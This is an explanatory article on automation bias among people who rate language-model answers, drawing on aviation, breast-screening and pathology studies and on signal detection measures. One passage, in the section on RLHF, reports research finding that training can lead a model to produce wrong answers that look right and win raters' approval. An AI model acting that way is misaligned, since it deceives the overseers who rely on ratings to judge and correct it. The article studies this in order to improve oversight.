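# Automation bias among human raters and judges of language-model outputs

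## Automation bias and how people rate model answers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. Psychologists first studied it in aviation, where pilots rely on computers to navigate and to warn them of failing equipment. The same problem now arises when companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have people rate their models' answers. The companies use those ratings to compare models and train later ones, so a model can learn to produce wrong answers that raters approved.

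Researchers divide the mistakes that result from automation bias into commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong automated recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight tasks, Skitka counts it as a commission error when people follow the system's recommendation without checking it, or follow it despite contrary evidence in plain view.

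A writer who accepts a spell-checker's suggestion to turn a correctly spelled surname into a common noun makes a commission error. If the writer types "form" for "from" and leaves it because no red line appeared, that is an omission error.

Automation bias can have much worse consequences than a typo. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver was watching a film. The paper also cites the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People there accepted the system's output despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. That system did not use AI, but automation bias can occur with any machine because it concerns how people treat the output.

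Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that people follow bad automated advice because they overlook signs that something is wrong or because they think the system's judgment is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. Its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to fix a wrong label when fixing it took extra effort, or when they held favourable attitudes toward AI.

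Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. They also point out that people hand work to AI because it is convenient, so a remedy that makes them do everything by hand removes that benefit. Their examples involve people using AI as a helper in diagnosis, writing or labelling, which is a different task from grading the AI's own answers.

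### What raters do

A rater is a person who scores, labels or checks model outputs, usually for pay. In the simplest version of the job, the rater scores a single answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a typical scale from 1 to 5, on which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. This scale combines correctness and clarity in one number. A rater who doesn't know whether an answer is correct can still see that it is clear, and people who read the score later can't tell whether it was given for correctness or clarity.

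More often, developers ask raters to choose between two answers to the same question. The rater picks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and developers usually reduce this to a winner and a loser before training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct, since Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018. But a rater who knew nothing about South African politics might have given the same label because of the answer's length and careful tone.

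A preferred answer can be wrong. As Lambert notes, it only has to be rated above the alternative shown, and sometimes both answers are wrong.

Other raters mark errors inside an answer, phrase by phrase, or write comments on it. This gives developers more to learn from but makes collection more complicated, and anything the rater fails to mark is treated as acceptable. In pre-annotation, an AI system fills in a label or value first, and the rater checks it and either accepts or corrects it.

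All of these ratings are noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Pooling many raters tends to average out this noise, but not a bias that most of them share, such as a preference for confident prose. That bias ends up in the training data and in the benchmark scores that developers compute from ratings to compare models.

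### From ratings to training

Ratings influence a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their ratings, score highly. Lambert describes the standard procedure in three steps.

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions and answer questions.
2. They collect human comparisons of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and returns a number predicting how well people would rate it.
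3. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the second step, developers usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices. The formula has no term for correctness, so correctness affects the scores only to the extent that it influenced those choices.

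*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and the automatic score that stands in for that person during training. Developers want correct outputs, but establishing correctness at scale is too expensive, so they collect human ratings. Gathering ratings for every answer during training is too slow, so they optimise the automatic score instead. That score reproduces the raters' weaknesses, and training a model to raise it may produce answers that look right but are wrong. In the paper's experiments, RLHF increased the rate at which people approved wrong answers.

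RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers also train models against automatic checks of correctness, and AI systems supply some of the feedback that once came only from people. Yet Lambert observes that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people must still create the benchmarks and true labels. Human ratings therefore matter most where no automatic check exists, which is also where raters have the least to check answers against.

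### Judging the answer, or judging with an assistant

Raters encounter automation in two ways. Sometimes they judge a model's answer, for example by deciding whether a chatbot's explanation of a tax rule is right. At other times an AI assistant helps them judge something by suggesting a label, listing possible bugs or arguing for a verdict. In the second case, the rater is like a pilot with a warning system or a doctor with diagnostic software.

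The standard definition of automation bias fits a rater who uses an AI assistant, because the evidence and the advice are separate and the rater can neglect the evidence and rely on the advice. The definition has to be stretched somewhat for a rater who works alone, because the answer is both the evidence and, in effect, the advice. A rater who approves a tax explanation because it reads well, without opening the tax code, has still let the output replace a check, and if the explanation is wrong, this amounts to a commission error. Omission errors are easiest to see with an assistant. If it lists two of a program's three bugs and the rater stops looking, the rater misses the third.

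Raters may still be prone to automation bias even though, unlike pilots, they usually have only one task in front of them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the older experiments, tied complacency, a slackening of attention to the automated system, to situations where manual tasks compete with monitoring. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, cites earlier findings of automation bias in single-task settings too, where the difficulty of verifying the output may contribute. Long technical answers are similarly hard to check in a few minutes.

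### How researchers measure over-acceptance

Researchers measure automation bias using answers whose correctness they already know. They rely on a gold label, the answer a study treats as true, which usually comes from experts working without a time limit or from automatic tests. This limits what they can measure. For example, Lambert prints two models' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. That question has no gold label, so it is unclear what wrongly approving a poem would mean.

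Where gold labels exist, the most direct measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters mark as correct. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. If 90 of 100 answers are correct and a rater approves all 100 without reading them, the rater is 90% accurate but has a false positive rate of 100%, having approved all 10 wrong answers.

A careful rater given the same set might approve 81 of the 90 correct answers and reject 7 of the 10 wrong ones. This rater is 88% accurate, compared with 90% for someone who approves every answer without reading it. But the false positive rate falls from 100% to 30%, and only 3 of the 84 approved answers are wrong, compared with 10 of 100. The careful rater also rejects some good answers, since 9 of the 16 rejected were correct.

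Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments from uncertain evidence, pulls apart two things that accuracy mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a rater tells right answers from wrong ones. The criterion is how much evidence the rater demands before approving, and so how far they lean towards "correct". As a chapter from the US National Academies explains, separating the two takes two measurements. For a rater of answers these are the hit rate H, the share of correct answers approved, and the false alarm rate F, the share of wrong answers approved, which is the false positive rate under another name. The usual formulas, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, are a standard reference, are:

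d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is sensitivity and c is the criterion. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The careful rater has H = 0.90 and F = 0.30, which gives d′ = 1.282 + 0.524 = 1.81. WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online statistics tutorial, gives the same result for these rates. The criterion is −0.38, a mild lean towards approving. For the rater who approved everything, both rates are 1 and the formulas give no finite value. The ratings alone don't reveal whether that rater is an expert or knows nothing.

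Comparisons between studies need to account for what the sign of the criterion means in each one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI systems as overseers of other AI systems, counts a rejected error as a hit, so a more negative criterion in that paper means a stronger tendency to reject.

Leaning towards "correct" is not automatically a bias. If nine answers in ten are correct, and approving a wrong answer costs no more than rejecting a correct one, a rater of limited sensitivity *should* lean that way. Under the usual assumption of two equally wide bell curves, the best criterion for a rater with the careful rater's sensitivity is −1.22:

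| Rater | Correct answers approved (of 90) | Wrong answers approved (of 10) | Accuracy | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 | 10 | 90% | 100% | – | – |
| Careful | 81 | 3 | 88% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Same sensitivity, best criterion for accuracy | about 88 | about 6 | 92% | 62% | 1.81 | −1.22 |

The most accurate of the three approves most of the wrong answers. But if approving a wrong answer does nine times the harm of rejecting a correct one, the best criterion becomes zero, and the false positive rate falls to about 18%. A high false positive rate is therefore not enough to show over-acceptance, which means approving wrong outputs more often than the available evidence and time warrant. Showing it also requires knowing how common wrong answers were, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how long a proper check would have taken.

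The two measures also suggest different remedies. A rater with a poor criterion may only need better incentives or a realistic idea of how often the model errs. Low sensitivity is harder to fix. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, people can miss relevant cues because of badly designed interfaces, too little time, or a lack of attention, motivation or training. *Beyond Accuracy* sets out two hypotheses that accuracy alone could not distinguish. A long, rigorous-looking chain of reasoning could make errors harder to spot, which lowers sensitivity, or it could invite more doubt, which shifts the criterion towards rejection and leads raters to reject some correct answers.

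When raters use an assistant, their false positive rate needs a baseline, since they might have made the same mistakes unaided. Researchers therefore look for over-reliance, which means doing worse with the assistant than without it on items where the assistant is wrong. The opposite failure, under-reliance, means giving a wrong answer when the assistant's answer was right. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a stricter test, proposed in an earlier medical review, which counts only the cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. This test isolates the harm done by the advice, but it requires raters to judge each item before seeing the advice, so they have already done the work they might otherwise have skipped.

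## Students and pilots with a fallible cockpit aid

To see what difference an automated aid makes, Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, tested 80 undergraduates on a simplified flight simulator.

The students used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Whenever their aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the matching button. If three gauges went red together, they had to press a reset button instead. Each student faced 100 of these events over eight short flights. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to press. It missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

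Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that it didn't announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six means 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

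Yet students did better with the aid than without it. They handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. The averages that Skitka gives allow a breakdown:

| Type of event | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
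| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" follows from the totals. On the silent events, Skitka counted any button press as a success, because a press showed the student had noticed something.

With the aid, students handled about 11 more ordinary events correctly, but about 6 fewer of the 12 on which it failed. If their habits had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. A student who always obeyed the aid and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88, almost as high as the aided group. These figures weight every event equally, but in a real cockpit a few missed radio calls matter much less than shutting down one engine by mistake.

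The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events and its instructions were right 94% of the time, but on average they put both figures at about 81%. They relied on it even though, by the rough calculation above, an aid that failed as often as they believed would have done more harm than good.

Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they gave these answers after the flights, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than why they did it.

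The relationship between individual students' estimates of the aid's reliability and their errors is less clear. Read literally, Skitka's correlations (−0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors) mean that students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions made fewer errors. Skitka's summary says the opposite, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. Even if the literal reading is right, distrust may not have led to fewer errors, because a student who catches a wrong instruction both avoids an error and learns that the aid makes mistakes.

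### Pilots and a false engine fire

Professional pilots have far more training than these students, and more reason to take a warning seriously. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

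In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. During one simulated flight, the automation falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots had been reminded of five other signs that accompany a real fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway.

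A pilot might reasonably act on a single alarm, because an engine fire can kill everyone on board. But when the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who had knowingly acted on one alarm would not have needed those cues, so the false memories suggest that some pilots believed they had checked. However, memory also fills gaps after the event, and an interview can't establish when the pilots imagined the cues.

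Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recount a study of pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tail. Pilots made better decisions with an aid than without one when it was right, but worse ones when it was wrong, even though they could feel cues from the aircraft that contradicted it. Wrong advice harmed their decisions more when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was.

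### A second pilot, training and accountability

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested whether a second person also catches the automation's mistakes, using 144 students, with 48 pairs and 48 people working alone. The simulator and the aid worked as before, with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions.

Skitka varied two other things at the same time. Some students learned only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, while others learned that they must. A third group also learned that they must check, and received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

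None of this reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Only explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors. Students who heard the explanation followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.31 for those who were only ordered to check and 3.84 for the rest. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) also found that training students reduced their commission errors but left omission errors unchanged.

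One likely reason for the difference is that a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check. When the aid stays silent, nothing prompts a check, so the person has to keep watching every gauge. The "Verify" label had a similar weakness because it appeared beside both right and wrong instructions and so did not indicate which ones were wrong.

Skitka gave each co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A co-pilot who only had to watch the gauges might have caught more. In a parallel study of professional pilots, NASA researchers found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews, but they had no single-pilot crews for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether the second pilot helped at all.

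In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic about training, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since Skitka's best-trained group still followed more than two out of six wrong instructions.

Holding people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found a benefit among people who saw themselves as accountable. In the 1998 pilot study, Mosier and colleagues assigned some pilots extra accountability, but it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is weaker evidence, since conscientious pilots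 may both feel more accountable and check more, regardless of what they are told. Telling professionals that they are responsible may add little to what they already believe.

### Three ways to follow wrong advice

A person who follows a wrong instruction from a machine may not have looked at the contrary evidence, may have looked without taking it in, or may have understood it and trusted the machine more. These explanations call for different remedies. Putting the evidence in plain view would help someone who hadn't looked, but not someone who had understood the evidence and trusted the machine anyway.

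Skitka tested whether people discount evidence they have seen. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft and hearing a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport.

A student who always sided with the computer would have scored +1, and one who always sided with the gauges would have scored −1. The students' average was 0.01. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable. In two further studies, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, the averages were −0.01 and 0.04.

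Students in these two studies did show a different preference, for action over inaction. When the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and the gauges showed nothing wrong, they leaned towards the computer (0.36). When the gauges indicated a shutdown and the computer did not, they leaned towards the gauges by about the same amount (−0.38). Some of the apparent deference to the aid in the cockpit experiments may therefore have been a preference for action, because the aid typically called for action when the gauges often implied that none was needed.

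Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look, not because they discount what they see. The scenarios only partly support this. They suggest that people don't favour a computer when they have both readings and both reliabilities on paper, but they can't show what people do in a busy simulator, where they have to seek out the readings themselves.

Manzey and colleagues trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an aid offered a diagnosis, and the students could check it by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs before ordering a repair. Each reading stayed hidden until clicked, so the computer logged every check.

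In the first experiment, 42 students worked with an aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of 14 students who worked without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Skitka's explanation fits only the 7 of those 18 students who had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to catch the error.

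Students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted it, while those who accepted the diagnosis spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. The students who accepted it still checked the readings but apparently stopped thinking about what they saw.

For the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues recruited 88 students and stopped the simulation straight after the aid's final, wrong diagnosis to ask what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis:

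- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they contained.
- One had opened them, reported them correctly and followed the aid anyway, without giving a clear reason.

Three of the four who misreported the readings remembered a normal nitrogen flow. The real flow was much lower, but a normal one would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. This closely resembles the pilots' memories of fire cues that never appeared, and is the closest thing to a replication of that finding. It also has the advantage of a computer log showing that the students opened the reading. The numbers are tiny, though, and a student might have read the value correctly and then misremembered it a minute later. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall all the readings, so forgetting alone is an unlikely explanation.

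### An explanation based on attention

In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, most of these errors are failures of attention. How readily a person relies on an aid depends on features of the system, the person and the situation, such as the aid's reliability and the person's attitude to technology and workload. Someone who relies on the aid pays less attention to the raw evidence. As long as the aid is right, this does no harm, so the person learns that checking is unnecessary and does less of it, which psychologists call learned carelessness. The habit continues until the person notices the aid failing, trusts it less and starts checking again.

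The model accounts for two of the three routes, because skipping a reading and looking at it absent-mindedly both involve withdrawn attention. It doesn't explain the student who knew the evidence and still sided with the aid, an error of judgment that seems to be rarer, at least in these experiments. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a consistent finding from a later study by Skitka's group, that believing computers make better decisions than people was only weakly related to commission errors.

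Manzey and colleagues also tested how experience changes reliance. Half of their 88 students saw the aid fail at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't seen it fail before. All of the students had been told in training that the aid was imperfect and that they should check it, but experiencing a failure seems to have made students more careful than the warning alone did. Trust slowly recovered as the aid worked properly again, but the students kept checking it.

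The results gave less support to the prediction that a long run of correct advice makes people careless. Among students who hadn't seen a failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, compared with 3 of 22 after 20. The difference could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. A laboratory session of a few hours may also be too short to produce the carelessness that develops over months of work.

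### Whether "bias" is the right word

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a bias. As Jovchevski and colleagues explain, some use the word neutrally for any assumption that narrows the possibilities when the evidence doesn't settle a question. On this view, biases are often useful, and people couldn't make decisions without them. Others reserve the word for a systematic departure from a standard of correct reasoning or conduct.

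Following an aid that is usually right is clearly a bias in the neutral sense. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that bias in the critical sense also requires the person to have had access to evidence contradicting the machine, and that errors caused by an unreasonable workload shouldn't count. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when every instrument agrees with it is therefore unlucky but not biased in the critical sense.

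Skitka's simulator meets these conditions fairly well. The gauges were on the screen, and the students knew the gauges were always right. Students without the aid caught 97% of the events that the aided group so often missed, so the workload didn't make the task impossible. The aided students' overall strategy was less clearly a mistake, since they scored higher than other students did without the aid. They would have done better still by checking the gauges whenever the aid announced something, but that would have taken more effort.

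Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people don't consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about it but follow the machine anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with giving up one's own judgment. The students who opened every reading and took in nothing fit neither description well, because they consulted the evidence but weren't aware of what it contained. Calling them negligent seems harsh when they had carried out every step of the check.

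The word can also lead readers to overlook the opposite mistake, relying too little on an aid. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err stop using it even though it outperforms them. Skitka's experiment focused on errors from relying too much on the aid, but the aided students also failed to respond correctly to about 5 of the 88 events on which it was right. Some of these failures were probably slips of the hand or lapses of attention, but in others a student may have doubted a correct instruction.

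## Doctors with fallible diagnostic software

Medical researchers have tested for automation bias in professionals doing familiar work, often with real patients' images. Much of this research is about breast screening, in which a reader, usually a radiologist or trained radiographer, examines X-rays of both breasts and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of the X-ray that might be cancer, so that the reader doesn't overlook them. It also marks a lot of healthy tissue. The R2 ImageChecker placed about two marks on an average case. When British researchers tested it in the early 2000s, 50 readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the marks and once without. On average, the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled.

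### Cancers that the software missed

The trial included about 16 cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, too few to show how readers respond to its failures. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases. Thirty were cancers, and the software had failed on 20 of them, marking only the wrong place on 11 and nothing on 9.

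Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the software's output and recalled 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were too hard, the researchers gave them to 19 other readers without the software, and they recalled 68%.

| Type of case | Number | Correct with software | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
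| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Without those six, readers still caught fewer unmarked cancers with the software (33%) than without it (54%).

The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they added the second group only after seeing the first group's results. But the group with the software had more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain its lower score.

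In a newer experiment, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers judge 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%.

Readers might miss unmarked cancers because they search less carefully, or because they notice something suspicious but take the missing mark as a sign that it is harmless. In the 2004 figures for unmarked cases, readers with the software recalled about half as many women as the other readers did, both among women with cancer (21% against 46%) and among those without it (6% against 12%). In signal detection terms, the criterion for recalling a woman rose from 0.64 to 1.18, while d′ fell from 1.07 to 0.75. This pattern could arise if readers demanded stronger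 evidence or if they barely looked at half of the unmarked cases.

Eye-tracking data from Chen's study provide some evidence that readers kept looking at the images when they used the AI. On cancers that the AI missed, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and their fixations lasted an average of 0.54 seconds with it and 0.56 without. These differences are small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity, but the averages could hide a failure to look at the cancer itself.

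Treating a missing mark as reassuring was also a reasonable habit. In the original trial, each set of 60 cases contained one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases, so an unmarked case had an 8% to 25% chance of being cancer. In the new set, the chance was 33%. Alberdi and colleagues hid this change, and some readers didn't notice it. Of the 10 who returned a questionnaire, 4 thought the software had missed the usual share of cancers, and 5 found its marks more useful than before.

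### Which readers the software helped

An average effect near zero can hide benefits for some readers and harm to others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for both in the data from the original 50 readers. They measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it unaided, and each reader's skill by a simple difference:

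skill = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy cases recalled

Without the software, the 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, where 0 is the score for recalling women at random and 1 is a perfect score.

With the software, the 44 less skilled readers detected the 45 easier cancers more often, by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 extra catches in 1,980 decisions. The 6 most skilled readers detected the 15 hardest cancers less often, by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 extra misses in 90 decisions.

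The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 hardest, where readers most needed help.

These results are exploratory, because Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing where the software seemed to help and harm. The best unaided readers may also have been partly lucky, and so would tend to do worse on another reading. The researchers doubt that this explains much, since readers' skill scores were only weakly related to the share of cancers they caught. If luck were the only cause, the top six would have fallen from 40% of hard cancers towards the 29% that the other readers caught unaided. They fell to about 26%, but with only six readers, that three-point difference means little.

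Skilled readers also have more to lose. Software can't cause a reader to miss a cancer that the reader would have missed anyway.

### Errors that look like over-reliance

It is tempting to conclude that readers missed unmarked cancers because they trusted the software too much. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that words such as "over-reliance" and "complacency" can hide other causes. They describe several ways in which software could make a reader miss more cancers even if the reader doesn't trust it:

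- Examining false marks takes time and concentration, so the reader may not finish searching the rest of the image.
- A correct mark among many obviously false ones may look false too.
- A screening programme can recall only so many women. If the marks lead readers to recall more women, readers may compensate by becoming stricter about unmarked areas.

The 2004 results give this argument some support. Readers with the software caught fewer of the cancers it had marked correctly than readers without it did (81% against 90%). Following the marks can't explain that, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

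The cause affects which remedy will work. A clinic could require readers to record a provisional decision before they see the software's marks. This might help readers who cut their search short because they expect the software to find everything. The extra step could make matters worse for readers who are short of time, and it may not help those who have become stricter about what counts as suspicious.

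Alberdi and colleagues don't rule out complacency. Their list of causes comes from their own studies and earlier literature, and it doesn't establish how common each cause is. But it does mean that a rise in missed cancers alone doesn't show that readers trusted the software too much.

### Wrong ratings at three levels of experience

CAD software marks areas for the reader to judge. Other systems suggest a verdict, which a doctor can follow even when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that includes how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggested ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

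| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggested rating was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got most of these mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow ratings that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

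Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists working without AI. The 12 mammograms with wrong AI ratings might have been harder than the rest. Still, it would be surprising if radiologists who rated about 80% of the others correctly could rate only 20% to 46% of these correctly on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, raises the separate concern that the AI system was simulated. The experiment therefore measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they use a real product.

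### Pathologists under time pressure

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) used a real AI model and measured how well doctors did without it. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a misleading result if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25%.

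The experts first judged the images without the AI. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with the AI's estimates, which were very accurate for about half of the images. The experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

The AI was less helpful for judging whether a sample passed the 25% threshold. In 38 of the 560 aided judgments, an expert who had been right without the AI followed its wrong estimate to the wrong side of the threshold. A correct AI estimate moved an expert to the right side in only 29. An aid can therefore make estimates more accurate on average while causing more wrong decisions than it corrects.

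Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. This understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 judgments include those in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. But some experts might have changed their minds without any advice. In the trial of the ImageChecker, readers changed their recall decision about 28% of the time between the two readings. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that judged the images twice unaided, so they couldn't subtract such inconsistency.

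For half of the images, the experts faced a ten-second countdown. They followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold in 19 of 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. These wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but the difference could be due to chance because there were only 19 in each group and their errors varied so much.

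Evidence from all the images is stronger. The researchers measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Someone who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

*Stuck on Suggestions*, a fuller analysis of this experiment, treats the movement towards the AI as anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to information seen first. It also cites research suggesting that moving about halfway towards advice is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. More troublingly, experts also moved towards the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, though they moved less.

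Advice may be particularly hard to resist when it matches a mistake the expert has already made. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a paper by the same team, examined cases where the expert's first estimate was wrong. When the AI erred in the same direction and its estimate was within 15 points of the expert's, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the expert's own had 0.25. When the two were further apart, the AI's weight was 0.43 and the expert's was 0.47. However, when two estimates are nearly identical, it is hard to tell which one the expert followed.

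### Physicians with advice from a language model

Language models can explain their advice at length, and a wrong explanation may sound as plausible as a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

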